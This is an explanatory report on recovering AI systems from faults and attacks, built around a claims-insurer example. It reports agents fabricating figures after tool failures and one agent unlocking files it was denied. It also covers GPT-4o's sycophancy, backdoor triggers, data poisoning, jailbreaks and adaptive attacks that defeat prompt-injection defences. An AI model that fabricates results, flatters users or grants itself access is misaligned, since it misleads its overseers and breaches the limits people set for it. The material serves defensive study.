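The type of fault mattered more than the model. When a tool denied permission, 78 per cent of runs ended in honest failure and 15 per cent in a fabricated answer. When a tool returned only part of the data, 38 per cent ended in a fabricated answer. One agent added up half the rows of a sales table and reported revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. Kaynar and colleagues also ran an experiment that changed only what the failed tool returned. Misleading partial data led to fabrication in 35 per cent of runs, compared with 16 per cent for an explicit denial. This is good evidence that the returned content itself affects how often agents fabricate answers.

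*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) found a similar gap across six models, 24 tasks and 1,920 trials. Agents treated a result as a problem in 91 per cent of trials when the tool returned an error message, but in only 59 per cent when it returned a plausible but wrong value. They also reported problems in 27 per cent of trials where the tool had worked properly, so not all of the 59 per cent is real detection.

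To measure recovery, Kraishan compared the final state of each trial with the state that the same model reached without a fault. Two fault-free runs of the same task agreed only 63 per cent of the time, so recovery rates of about 60 per cent after timeouts, renamed parameters and wrong values are within normal variation. Only a missing tool clearly did harm, with a recovery rate of 40 per cent. Without the repeated fault-free runs, all four faults would have looked harmful. The insurer could make the same mistake if it measured Q₀ on a single day.

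The figure for wrong values can overstate how well agents recover, because the comparison covers what an agent did to its environment but not what it told the user. An agent that reads a false price and repeats it to a customer can still count as recovered.

In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested larger models on a benchmark called ToolMaze. They measured the share of tasks an agent completed, the share of failures it encountered and recovered from, and the number of unnecessary tool calls it made while recovering. The benchmark's faults are either explicit (with an error message) or silent, and either temporary or permanent. The table gives the percentage of tasks that two of the models completed, with and without a prompt that warned them about failures.

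| Model | No fault | Explicit, temporary | Explicit, permanent | Silent, temporary | Silent, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0 | 49.0 | 27.0 | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, warned | 76.3 | 75.5 | 39.5 | 27.8 | 25.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 71.3 | 59.8 | 30.0 | 6.8 | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, warned | 68.8 | 65.3 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 34.0 |

The warning helped both models a lot, but similar instructions did little in other studies. Kraishan told two models to check every result, but they got no better at detecting wrong values. Kaynar and colleagues tried an instruction never to make up values, which reduced fabrication overall from 17 to 14 per cent but didn't help when the data were incomplete. One possible reason is that some silent faults are easier to spot than others. A model that is looking for errors can recognise that a negative stock count,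 an example from Zhu and colleagues, is impossible, whereas a price that is 30 per cent too high looks like any other price.

Advice on how to recover has also had mixed results. In *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026), which planned 1,944 runs, the advice changed the success rate by −8.3, 0 and +1.1 percentage points in three comparisons, though the last two results are inconclusive because of missing data. Revised advice, tested on six related tasks, raised the number of successful runs from 142 to 161 out of 192. Two stronger models already completed the recoverable tasks, so the advice could not improve their results there.

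How an agent receives an error message can also affect whether it succeeds. Woo and colleagues kept the failed call in the conversation and added a new user turn describing the error and what to do about it. On ToolMaze's explicit errors, this raised success by 14 points for small open models and 11 points for larger ones. On Kraishan's tasks, which include silent faults, they found no measurable gain.

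Diagnosing the problem seems to be the main difficulty. In *Beyond Function Calling*, Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026) built 1,106 tasks that always remained solvable, for instance by retrying, switching tools or comparing sources. The best of twelve models solved 51 per cent. Hints about the particular problem helped models solve many of the tasks they had failed, while extra attempts and reasoning helped less.

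Benchmarks also define success differently. *Bench2Robust* (2026) includes tasks that become impossible, where the right action is to stop. Its main evaluation leaves these tasks out because the existing scoring gives no credit for stopping, and rewarding it might teach agents to give up too soon. Some other benchmarks record only which action did best. Xu, Yang and colleagues prove in *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026) that such a measure can't distinguish two actions that succeed 90 and 80 per cent of the time from two that succeed 20 and 10 per cent of the time. An insurer that picked its fallback this way would know which option was better but not whether either was good enough.

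Checks outside the agent look more promising than instructions to it. Kaynar and colleagues added a monitor in which a second model watches for trouble after an error and ordinary code checks whether the figures in the final answer match what the tools returned. The monitor raised correct recovery from 46 to 56 per cent and cut fabrication from 17 to 11 per cent. With partial data, however, fabrication fell only from 38 to 32 per cent. Most of these runs produced no error to trigger the monitor, and a total computed from half the rows still matches the rows the agent received.

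The monitor in *Outcome Monitors* (2026) attaches a note to the tool's result with a description of the problem and the tools that could help. According to Woo and colleagues, this raised success on ToolMaze from 11 to 28 per cent across four models. The insurer could use a simpler check. If its price database sent the number of matching rows along with the rows, ordinary code could detect a truncated result and make a silent failure explicit.

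Better recovery can conflict with security. In most of their runs, Kaynar and colleagues stopped agents from changing file permissions. When they lifted this restriction for tasks in which the agent was denied access to a file, DeepSeek-V4's rate of correct recovery rose from 10 to 82 per cent, because it could give itself access. That is useful if someone set the permission by mistake. But if the insurer locked a folder of medical reports on purpose, an agent that unlocks it to finish a claim breaches confidentiality. The error message is the same in both cases, so a person should decide whether to unlock the folder.

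## Returning to normal after an accident and after an attack

To return an AI system to normal performance, staff have to contain the damage, find the cause, choose a trusted state, restore it, verify that the system works normally, reopen it to users and watch for a relapse. A trusted state is a version of the model, data and configuration that staff know to be free of the fault or compromise. These steps apply after both accidents and attacks, but an adversary makes nearly all of them harder.

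### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

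OpenAI's staff monitored early use and feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they started to restore the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. Users had the old version back about five days after the release began.

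The company's explanation of the cause was tentative. The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One of them rewarded the model in training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Staff knew which update had introduced the problem, so they could remove it before they were sure of the cause and study it afterward.

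Testing before the release had missed the fault. The automated evaluations mostly looked good, but none of those OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, but this was weak evidence. People often like agreeable answers, so the trial was biased in the same direction as the training. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

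Fortunately, the fault showed up in ordinary conversations, and there were many of them. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the rollback, gives a figure of 500 million users a week. Willison (2025), who had found that statement thin, compared the longer account to a good post-mortem of an outage, except that the incident was a "personality bug". The recovery also resembled that from a bad software release, because OpenAI knew when the fault began, had an older version to go back to, and faced nobody trying to bring the fault back.

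### Containing an attack without losing the evidence

The forged price list in the claims assistant's document store is a harder case. Suppose it arrives on 1 March, attached to an ordinary claim, and lists bumpers for one make of car at twice their real price. On 29 March a handler notices that the estimates for this make are oddly high.

The insurer first has to stop losing money. It can disconnect the assistant from the store, hold all pending payments for that make and have handlers look up prices themselves. In an abstract for a May 2026 NIST workshop on AI incidents, Robert Saul, who runs an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, describes choosing between stopping an agent mid-task, rolling back a model and isolating a document store that other systems depend on. Each has side effects. If the insurer stops the assistant halfway through a claim, the assistant may have sent the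 money but not recorded the payment.

The quickest fix is usually the best one after an accident, but after an attack a quick fix can destroy evidence. A handler who deletes the forged list immediately may also delete its date, its sender and its link to the claim it came with, so staff should copy the store and the logs before they change anything. The attacker may also notice the response. If the insurer suddenly rejects every claim for one make of car, the fraudster can guess why and may switch to another document he planted earlier. Watching an intruder for a while before shutting him out, as some investigators like to do, is rarely worth it when every hour costs the insurer money.

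Finding the cause is also harder. OpenAI had only a few recent changes to examine, whereas the insurer doesn't know at first whether it is dealing with a forgery or a badly scanned document. It needs to know for which claims the assistant retrieved the list, which it can find out only if its software recorded this at the time. Another speaker at the NIST workshop, Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity, argues that investigations of agents fail unless the organisation has captured a "reproducibility envelope" before the incident. For the claims assistant, this record would include the model version, the prompt, the retrieved documents, the settings and every call to the payment tool. James Perry of CrowdStrike, another security company, says AI infrastructure is often unlogged.

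These speakers' companies sell security or cloud services, and the abstracts contain no measurements of how often investigations fail. The point about records is still convincing, because a language model may give a different answer when an investigator repeats the question.

### Choosing a state to trust

Restoring the latest backup, from the night of 28 March, would bring back the forged list, which is in every backup since 1 March. The 28 February backup doesn't contain the list, but that alone doesn't make it a trusted state, because 1 March is only the date of the earliest forgery anyone has found. The fraudster may have tried out a smaller one in January.

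After an accident, a release log often shows the date of the harmful change, and the version before it is a good candidate to restore. An attacker has reason to hide when he got in and may have altered the log, so the insurer has to decide how far back to go. If it adds 300 documents a day, restoring the backup from 28 February leaves 8,400 newer documents to check and add again, while going back to the end of December leaves 26,100. It could check documents from customers first, since the known forgery arrived that way, but the fraudster may also have found another route.

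Digital signatures help only with part of this. Sen and Dasgupta describe secure boot, in which a device checks the signature on its software as it starts, and remote attestation, in which another machine verifies the device's software before letting it join a network. These techniques can show that nobody has altered a file since it was signed. But if the insurer signs its document store on 15 March with the forged list already in it, the signature will still be valid.

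A trusted state also has to be complete. The assistant's behaviour depends on the model, the prompt, the documents, the search settings and the tool permissions, and nobody has tested a February document store with a March prompt. Since the insurer rents its model, it may not be able to get the February version back, because the provider could have retired it. An insurer that wants to be able to roll back should ask how long the provider keeps old versions, and test its saved states from time to time by starting one.

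### What the forged list has already influenced

Deleting the forged list doesn't undo its influence. Suppose the assistant used it for 60 claims before anyone noticed. Those inflated assessments are now in the store, where the assistant retrieves past claims as examples. The next time a bumper of that make comes in, the assistant may retrieve several recent claims at the forged price and repeat the mistake, adding another inflated assessment to the store.

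The error can also get into the model. Suppose the insurer fine-tunes its model (trains it a little further) every month on recent assessments. If the mid-March round included 20 of the 60 inflated assessments, the new model may have learned the false price, and emptying the document store would not remove it.

To clean all this up, the insurer needs to trace its models' lineage, meaning the data and earlier versions that went into each one. Saul points out that the engineers who know this lineage may never have taken part in responding to an incident. They need to be involved, because the security staff may not know that the fine-tuning happened.

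If a faulty update scrambled a price list, the errors would also spread to later assessments and models. But accidental damage tends to be easy to notice, as when every price is off by a factor of 100. A competent forger picks a price that a busy handler will accept, so the forgery has more time to spread.

The fine-tuned model is fairly cheap to replace. The insurer can throw it away, remove the 60 assessments from the training data and fine-tune the provider's original model again. A developer that finds poisoned data in a large model's main training run has a much bigger problem, since repeating that run may take months and be very expensive. Machine unlearning, which means removing the influence of chosen training data from a finished model without retraining it in full, would be valuable in such cases.

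### Unlearning as a repair

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested whether eight unlearning methods could repair poisoned models. They used ResNet-18, an image classifier, and a 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a language model, fine-tuned to judge whether film reviews were positive. They poisoned 1.5 to 2.5 per cent of the training data, then gave each method a complete list of the poisoned samples and up to 10 per cent of the computing used for the original training. They compared the results with models retrained without the poison.

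The researchers used four kinds of poison. Indiscriminate poison lowers a model's accuracy in general. Targeted poison makes an image classifier mislabel a few images the attacker has chosen. A backdoor makes the language model give the attacker's answer whenever a review contains a certain trigger word. The fourth kind is random noise added to some samples. It does little harm but leaves a measurable trace in the trained model, which let the researchers check whether unlearning had removed the samples' influence.

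None of the eight methods matched retraining across all of these. One simple method just continues training on the clean data. With 1,250 indiscriminately poisoned images, it raised the image classifier's accuracy from 69.6 to 86.7 per cent, close to the 89.2 per cent of a retrained model. The method usually failed against targeted poison, but general accuracy stayed high, so a developer looking only at accuracy would think that the model had recovered.

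Gradient ascent, which reverses the training steps for the poisoned samples, reduced the effect of targeted poison on the image classifier but not on GPT-2. When the images were poisoned indiscriminately, it left the classifier no more accurate than random guessing among the ten classes.

A common test of unlearning is whether membership inference can still identify the deleted samples. Most of the methods did well on a standard version of this test, but the noise showed that the samples still influenced the model.

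Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons for the failures. Poisoned samples move a model's parameters further than ordinary samples do, so a small amount of computation may not be enough to move them back. Poisoned samples may also move the parameters in directions that training on clean data hardly affects. The researchers found support for both reasons in simple regression models, but that isn't enough to show that the same thing happens in a large language model.

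Both tested models are tiny by current standards, and the numbers may not carry over to larger ones. The test was also easier than the insurer's task in one respect, because the methods received every poisoned sample, while the insurer has only the forgeries it has found. Complete retraining has the same weakness, because any undiscovered poison goes back into the new model.

Later work reached similar results. *MUBox* (2025), an evaluation framework for unlearning, also uses ResNet-18 and assumes that the owner has identified the poison. When an attacker had flipped the labels of some images, a method based on sparsity, which pushes many parameters towards zero, gave the best balance between removing the poison and keeping the model useful. Another method maintained accuracy with 2,500 poisoned images but not with 5,000. Success varied considerably with the type of attack and its setting.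 So unlearning sometimes works, but developers can't rely on it unless they know what kind of attack they face, which they may not know after a real attack.

Deleting data can even trigger an attack. *Hidden Poison* (Di, Douglas and colleagues) describes an attacker who adds samples that together have almost no effect on the model. The attacker then asks for some of them to be deleted, perhaps under a privacy law, and the remaining samples harm the model. Developers should therefore test a model after a deletion as carefully as after any other change.

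### Verifying "normal" when outputs vary

Before reopening, the insurer has to verify that the restored assistant works normally. It can compare how often something goes wrong now with how often it did before the incident. With a payroll program, it could instead rerun last month's payroll and compare every figure. This doesn't work well for a language model, which may word the same assessment differently each time or arrive at a slightly different sum, so a difference between the old and new outputs is not evidence of a fault.

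For ordinary mistakes, the insurer compares the assistant's error rate with the rate before the event. The assistant normally gets 5 per cent of claims wrong, so a test on 300 claims should produce about 15 errors. Suppose the insurer keeps the assistant closed whenever it finds 23 or more. If the error rate is still 5 per cent, the insurer will keep it closed wrongly about 3 per cent of the time. If the rate has doubled to 10 per cent, the test will catch this more than nine times in ten. A test of this size would usually miss a rise from 5 to 6 per cent.

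Other failures should never happen at all, such as a payment to an account that doesn't belong to the customer. Suppose the assistant processes 300 test claims and makes no such payment. The true failure rate could still be above zero, and the insurer may have been lucky. If the rate is p, the chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1 per cent and n at 300, this is

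0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

If the failure rate were 1 per cent or more, there would be no failures in 300 trials at most about one time in twenty. Statisticians would therefore put the rate below about 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence after such a result. This is an example of the rule of three, which sets the upper limit at about 3/n after n trials with no failures. The rule doesn't apply if there are any failures. A single failure in 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6 per cent.

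A limit of one per cent would still allow two wrong payments an hour if the insurer handles 200 claims an hour. To lower the limit to 1 in 10,000, the insurer would need 30,000 clean trials, or 150 hours of normal traffic. It could go faster by replaying old claims, as long as the payment tool is simulated and the claims resemble current ones. If it ran one claim 300 times, it would learn about that claim but very little about the others.

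Testers also count a trial as a failure only if they are looking for that kind of failure. OpenAI could have run far more than 300 conversations through its updated model without finding the problem, because its release tests had no score for sycophancy. It started adding one after the rollback.

### Why clean tests don't rule out a hidden trigger

The rule of three assumes that the test claims come from the same mix as the claims that could do harm. This is reasonable after an accident. If a faulty update makes the assistant misread one invoice in 50, about 6 in 300 test invoices will be misread.

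An attacker can make the assumption false. Suppose the March fine-tuning left a backdoor in the model, so that it approves any invoice with a certain phrase in the footer, and this phrase turns up by chance in 1 ordinary claim in 100,000. A test of 300 ordinary claims has about a 0.3 per cent chance of including the phrase. The insurer will almost certainly get a clean result and correctly conclude that fewer than 1 per cent of ordinary claims fail. But the fraudster puts the phrase in every invoice he sends, so the failure rate for his claims is 100 per cent.

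More testing helps only a little. By the same rule, the insurer would need to test 300,000 ordinary claims to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the phrase at least once. If the fraudster has picked a string of characters that never occurs in honest invoices, no number of ordinary claims will be enough. He also has good reason to leave the rest of the assistant's behaviour alone, since other errors would attract attention. The targeted attacks that Pawelczyk and colleagues used likewise leave performance on other inputs intact.

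The insurer can improve its tests by using what it has learned about the attack, including the affected make of car, invoices from the garages that profited, and phrases from the forged documents. Experts can also test the restored system by attacking it, but they may not guess the trigger phrase. So where there is real doubt about a model, it is safer to discard it and build a new one from data that staff have checked than to keep testing it. A limit on what the assistant can pay without a handler's approval also helps, because it works whether or not anyone has found the trigger.

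### Reopening a changed system

After the rollback, OpenAI could let people use the old GPT-4o straight away, without waiting for the changes it planned, because the fault would return only if the company made a similar mistake in a later update. OpenAI decided that problems with a model's behaviour, such as hallucination or a bad personality, could block a release, and that it would give more weight to testers' impressions even when the numbers looked good. It also planned to let some users choose to try new versions early.

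The insurer can't reopen in the same way. Its February system accepted a price list from a customer and filed it with the genuine ones. Restoring that system exactly would restore this weakness, and the fraudster could send the same list again the next morning. Recovery from an attack therefore has to include changing the system, and the insurer has to make the decisive changes before it reopens. It could keep customers' attachments apart from its own reference documents and allow only two named employees to add price lists. If the attacker got in with a stolen password, the insurer has to replace that too.

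Some accidents also require a change before reopening. If a pipe above the server room burst because it was old, it should be replaced before new servers are put under it. After the storm, restoring last month's model would still leave the insurer unable to price roofs. The need for a change depends mainly on whether the cause is likely to return. Staff can often estimate this from experience after an accident, but if an attack made money, they should assume it will be repeated, probably in a modified form.

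Changing the system makes verification harder, because the insurer no longer has an exact baseline. The new checks might reject genuine price lists or slow the assistant down. It makes sense to reopen in stages and compare the results with those from before March. On the first day, for example, the assistant could process a tenth of the claims, with a handler approving every payment. If the assistant is now a little slower but no longer takes prices from strangers, the insurer may have to accept slightly lower performance as the new normal.

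### Adapting safeguards after a jailbreak

Developers of large models go through this kind of recovery often. They train their models to refuse dangerous requests and add classifiers, which are separate models that screen users' inputs and the main model's outputs. A jailbreak is a prompting technique that gets past these safeguards. When a developer discovers one, restoring the classifier that was in use the day before does not help, because the jailbreak got past that version.

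Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, suggested that developers should get good at noticing new jailbreaks and quickly blocking similar ones, instead of relying on a safeguard that nobody can break. They tested five methods for doing this on three models, including GPT-4o, against six jailbreak strategies. In the best method, a language model wrote up to 1,000 variants of each observed jailbreak, and the researchers fine-tuned a classifier on these variants and harmless queries.

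After the classifier had seen one example of each strategy, the success rate fell by 99.6 per cent for attacks of the same kind and by 93.6 per cent for modified attacks. Much of the improvement came from the variants. The average success rate across both kinds of attack was 12 per cent without them and about 1.3 per cent with the full number. The classifier refused only slightly more harmless queries than before.

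These results were impressive in 2024, but they depended on favourable conditions. The researchers assumed that the developer can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards. They also chose the modified attacks in advance, while a real attacker can study the new defence for gaps. They acknowledged that rapid response suits failures that each do little harm, since a patch the next day is too late if one answer is enough to cause a disaster.

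Rapid response has since moved from a benchmark into real products, which has made the adaptation process itself a target. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) report that Anthropic uses the approach in its safeguards, and show that attackers can poison the examples such a classifier learns from. A safeguard that keeps learning from attacks therefore needs its own trusted states, so that the developer can undo a bad update. The developer also has to check each update on both jailbreaks and harmless queries, since a classifier that blocks everything is useless.

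Sometimes new training examples aren't enough and the developer has to change the design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic replaced a system that examined requests and responses separately. Testers had found ways to make each look harmless on its own. The new classifier reads the response together with the request. Testers trying to break it found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old design.

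This is about half as many weaknesses per query, but the numbers are small. At the old rate, testers would have found about four weaknesses in 226,000 queries, and about one time in five they would have found two or fewer by luck alone. The time they needed is further evidence of an improvement. Four jailbreaks of the old system worked on all eight dangerous questions in the test, and these took an average of 27 hours each to find. Testers found only one such jailbreak for the new design, after 100 hours.

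The new classifier cost about 50 per cent more to run, so Anthropic redesigned the system further, with a cheap first check on all traffic and a closer look at suspicious exchanges. The final version flagged 0.05 per cent of real traffic, whereas the original system had refused 0.38 per cent. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks on it, nobody found a jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. But that result depends on who is looking and for how long. Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme, which pays people to find weaknesses, had also found no such jailbreak in an intermediate version, and experts working outside the programme later broke it with a lot of effort and automated tools.

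Adaptation doesn't always require training. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes a defence that stores rules, each labelled with a type of attack. If a request fits none of the known types and the system later classifies the response as unsafe, one of its agents writes a new rule and a new label. If a rule turns out to be a mistake, staff can read it and delete it, which is harder to do with a change that fine-tuning has spread across millions of parameters.

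After repairing a safeguard by any method, a developer should test it on attacks that weren't used in the repair. In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025), researchers sort known jailbreaks into types, train a detector on all the types except one, test it on the one they left out, and repeat this for every type. A detector that does well only on the types it has seen has probably memorised old attacks. The procedure can't test a detector on types of jailbreak that nobody has thought of yet.

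The insurer could do something similar while it watches the reopened assistant. Every week, an employee could submit a few kinds of forged document, such as a price list, a repair invoice or a letter supposedly from a manufacturer, and check whether any of them changes an assessment. The employee should keep inventing new forgeries, because the fraudster will too. The insurer should also keep its backups from before March for longer than usual, in case someone finds an earlier forgery and the insurer has to choose a trusted state again.

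## Preventing attacks, and the losses that recovery cannot undo

After the forged price list, the insurer could clean its document store and try to recover the overpaid money. It can't recover in the same way if a thief copies its customers' medical reports. It still has the originals, so it has nothing to restore, and it can't erase what the thief has learned. It has to prevent such a theft or stop it in progress. NIST's description of security includes two ways to do this, avoiding attacks and protecting against them.

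### Avoidance and protection

Avoidance removes the opportunity for an attack, while protection makes the opportunity harder to use. If the claims assistant can't open medical reports, no prompt injection can make it reveal one. If it can open them but a filter checks its answers for medical details, an attacker can look for a wording that gets past the filter.

The insurer can avoid attacks by exposing less and granting fewer permissions. It could delete medical reports once the law no longer requires it to keep them, let the assistant read only the claim it is working on, and provide the payment tool only for tasks that involve a payment. The October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA recommends similar steps for organisations that train or test agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, these include least-privilege access (each component gets only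 the permissions its task requires), single-use infrastructure, and a strict list of network addresses the agent may contact.

Protection includes access control, vetted data, input filters and guarded model weights. The insurer can require a login, check price lists before they enter the store and screen PDFs for hidden instructions. The model provider is responsible for guarding the weights. If the weights take up 500 gigabytes, for example, a thief with a connection of one gigabit per second could copy them in about 67 minutes. If the provider limits outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights to one megabit per second, copying them takes 46 days, and the model can still send out roughly 20,000 words a second.

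Some measures, such as a list of permitted addresses, both reduce exposure and control access. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework puts most measures of both kinds under its "Protect" function. The draft Cyber AI Profile proposes a priority from 1 to 3 for each of the framework's subcategories, according to Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*.

The distinction is still useful because avoidance doesn't depend on recognising an attack. A filter has to classify every document correctly, including those written to fool it, but no document can make the assistant use a permission it doesn't have. The drawback is that the assistant can do less. If it can't read medical reports, it can't assess injury claims, so handlers would have to assess them all.

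### Attacks by the property they violate

The insurer needs to know what harm each attack could do before it decides what to avoid and what to protect against. NIST's March 2025 taxonomy, AI 100-2 E2025, by Hamin and five co-authors, has an index that sorts attacks mainly by the property they violate. It covers predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts, separately from generative AI, which produces text or images. The table lists some attacks under each heading, with examples from the insurer.

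| Heading in the index | Predictive AI | Generative AI | At the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | Poisoning; inputs that use excessive time or energy | Data poisoning; prompt injection | Huge claim files keep the model busy |
| Integrity | Evasion; targeted and backdoor poisoning | Prompt injection; backdoor poisoning | A forged price list raises payments |
| Privacy | Membership inference; model extraction | Extraction of training data or prompts; compromise of connected resources | The assistant reveals a stranger's file |
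| Misuse | None | Prompt injection | A prompt gets the model past its safeguards |
| Supply chain | Model poisoning | Model poisoning | A model arrives with a backdoor in it |

"Privacy" replaces confidentiality here. Hamin and colleagues explain that researchers in this field tend to use the word for attacks on the model's own secrets, such as its weights, as well as for attacks that expose people's data. Unlike the other headings, "supply chain" describes a route into the system. A poisoned model from a supplier could damage any of the three properties.

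For generative AI, prompt injection appears under four of the five headings, so the insurer can learn little about the loss from a technique's name. A hidden instruction in a PDF might make the assistant stop working, change a payment or send out another customer's file. The insurer can restart the assistant and may be able to reclaim the money, but it can't undo the disclosure of the file.

The taxonomy also leaves out attacks that don't exploit the statistical nature of machine learning, which it leaves to traditional cybersecurity. Its index therefore includes rebuilding a model from its answers but not breaking into a server and copying the weights, even though copying the weights gives the thief a similar or better model. Cryptography can keep data secret during training, but Hamin and colleagues warn that someone who queries the finished model may still extract information about the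 data.

Hamin and four of the same co-authors wrote the November 2026 draft, SP 2400-102 E2026, which builds on the earlier series. The main changes are its focus on agents and a separate index of attacks on them, which NIST has added alongside the general one. The 2025 edition's section on agents took up less than a page.

Several features of the draft were already in the 2025 edition. SC Media's *NIST releases new AI attack taxonomy with expanded GenAI section* reports that the 2025 edition renamed the "abuse" class "misuse", separated data poisoning from model poisoning in the supply chain, and expanded its discussion of theoretical limits. A separate index for agents makes sense for a system like the claims assistant, because an attack on it can result in a payment as well as a bad answer.

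### What a guarantee covers

Cryptographers can often prove that a method is secure under stated conditions. Hamin and colleagues write that no comparable proofs exist for the machine learning algorithms in wide use, and that developers mostly adopt defences because they seem to work. Researchers can, however, prove that a defence works against some narrow kinds of attack. Randomized smoothing is a well-known example that shows both the value and the limits of such guarantees.

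Suppose the insurer has a second model that sorts photos of damaged cars into "repair" and "write-off". An attacker can sometimes flip the answer by changing pixels so slightly that nobody would notice. Smoothing makes this harder. The software makes many copies of the photo, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, has the model classify them all and returns the most common answer. The noise is much larger than the attacker's change and tends to drown it out.

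Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how large a change the smoothed model can withstand. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and p the probability that the model labels a noisy copy "repair". With two classes, and p above one half, the answer stays "repair" for any changed photo that is closer to the original than the certified radius:

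R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, because a normally distributed quantity is less than 2.33 standard deviations above its mean 99 per cent of the time. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is about 1.16. Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with black as 0 and white as 1. Cohen and colleagues note that a change of size 1.0 could alter one pixel by 255 brightness levels (the full range), 100 pixels by 25 levels each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each.

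The proof considers the worst model for the defender. When the attacker moves the photo by a distance d, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it. A boundary between the two answers changes the label of the most copies when it is a flat surface at right angles to this movement. The share of copies still labelled "repair" is then Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). In the example, a move of 1.0 leaves 63 per cent of the copies labelled "repair", still a majority, but a move of 1.5 leaves only 25 per cent. The certified radius is the distance at which the share falls to one half.

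Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the insurer would have to estimate it from a sample. If 300 fresh noisy copies are all classified as "repair", the rule of three gives a p of at least 0.99 with 95 per cent confidence, and so a radius of 1.16. With 30,000 copies and no exceptions, p would be at least 0.9999 and the radius 1.86. A hundred times as much computing increases the radius by only 60 per cent, and there is still a small chance that the guarantee is wrong.

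The insurer has no guarantee beyond the radius. Cohen and colleagues proved that for any larger change there is some model with the same p whose answer would flip. The insurer's own model might withstand the change, but the insurer can't tell from p alone. The guarantee is also only that the answer stays the same, so if the smoothed model mistakes a write-off for a repair, it will repeat the mistake on every photo within the radius.

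The guarantee also doesn't cover other kinds of attack, such as stickers, forged price lists or stolen passwords. A sticker that covers 50 by 50 pixels and changes each by 100 levels is a change of size 20, far outside the radius, although an adjuster would easily see the car behind it. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes later work that certifies regions of other shapes, along with negative results that show limits of the method. Language is even harder to certify, because adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, and a prompt injection may add whole paragraphs.

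Noise also reduces accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of photos in many classes, a smoothed model with σ = 0.25 classified 67 per cent of photos correctly, and Cohen and colleagues could certify a correct answer at radius 0.5 for 49 per cent. With σ = 1.0, accuracy fell to 44 per cent, and only 12 per cent had a certified correct answer at radius 3.0. These results date from 2019, and other researchers soon enlarged the certified radii. The insurer would still have to decide how many genuine photos it is willing to misclassify in exchange for the guarantee.

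### Defences against attackers who adapt

Most defences for language models come with no proof that they work, so confidence in them depends on how people test them. Developers often replay a fixed list of old attacks, but a defence can do very well on such a test and still fail against an attacker who studies it.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested how well twelve published defences withstand attackers who adapt. Some of the defences were meant to stop jailbreaks and others prompt injection. The researchers, who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used automated methods that propose an attack, measure how well it works and improve on it. They also held an online competition with more than 500 participants. The table shows how often the automated attacks succeeded.

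| Type of defence | Defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting | Over 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | Every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI Detector | Over 90% |
| | PromptGuard | Over 90% |
| | Model Armor | Over 90% |
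| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Check that relies on a secret | Data Sentinel | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The same defences had seemed strong in easier tests, where a fixed set of attacks succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching and 2 per cent against MetaSecAlign. People outperformed the automated search on a selected set of scenarios and defences. The search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the human participants, taken together, found a successful attack every time.

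Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it takes. They gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, for the filters, access to the confidence scores, so these percentages don't predict how often a fraudster would beat the insurer's filter. They also used different benchmarks for different defences, so PIGuard's 71 per cent doesn't prove that it is the best of the twelve. Combining several filters didn't solve the problem. The researchers still consider filters useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks, and most people who try to cheat an insurer are probably unsophisticated.

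Stopping a more determined attacker can take a lot of resources, but so can mounting the attack. Testers needed 100 hours to break Anthropic's newer classifiers. That is a real gain even though the defence eventually failed, because many attackers would give up sooner or choose an easier target. But it offers little protection for a secret that is worth 100 hours of work.

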